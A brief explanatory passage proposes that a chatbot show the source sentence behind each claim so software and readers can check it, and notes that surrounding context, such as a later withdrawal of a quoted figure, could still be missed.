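A chatbot could make its claims easier to check by showing, next to each one, the source sentence it relied on. Software can confirm that the quotation appears on the cited page, and a reader can compare it with the claim in a few seconds. The reader would still miss anything important in the surrounding text, such as a later paragraph reporting that a quoted figure had been withdrawn.
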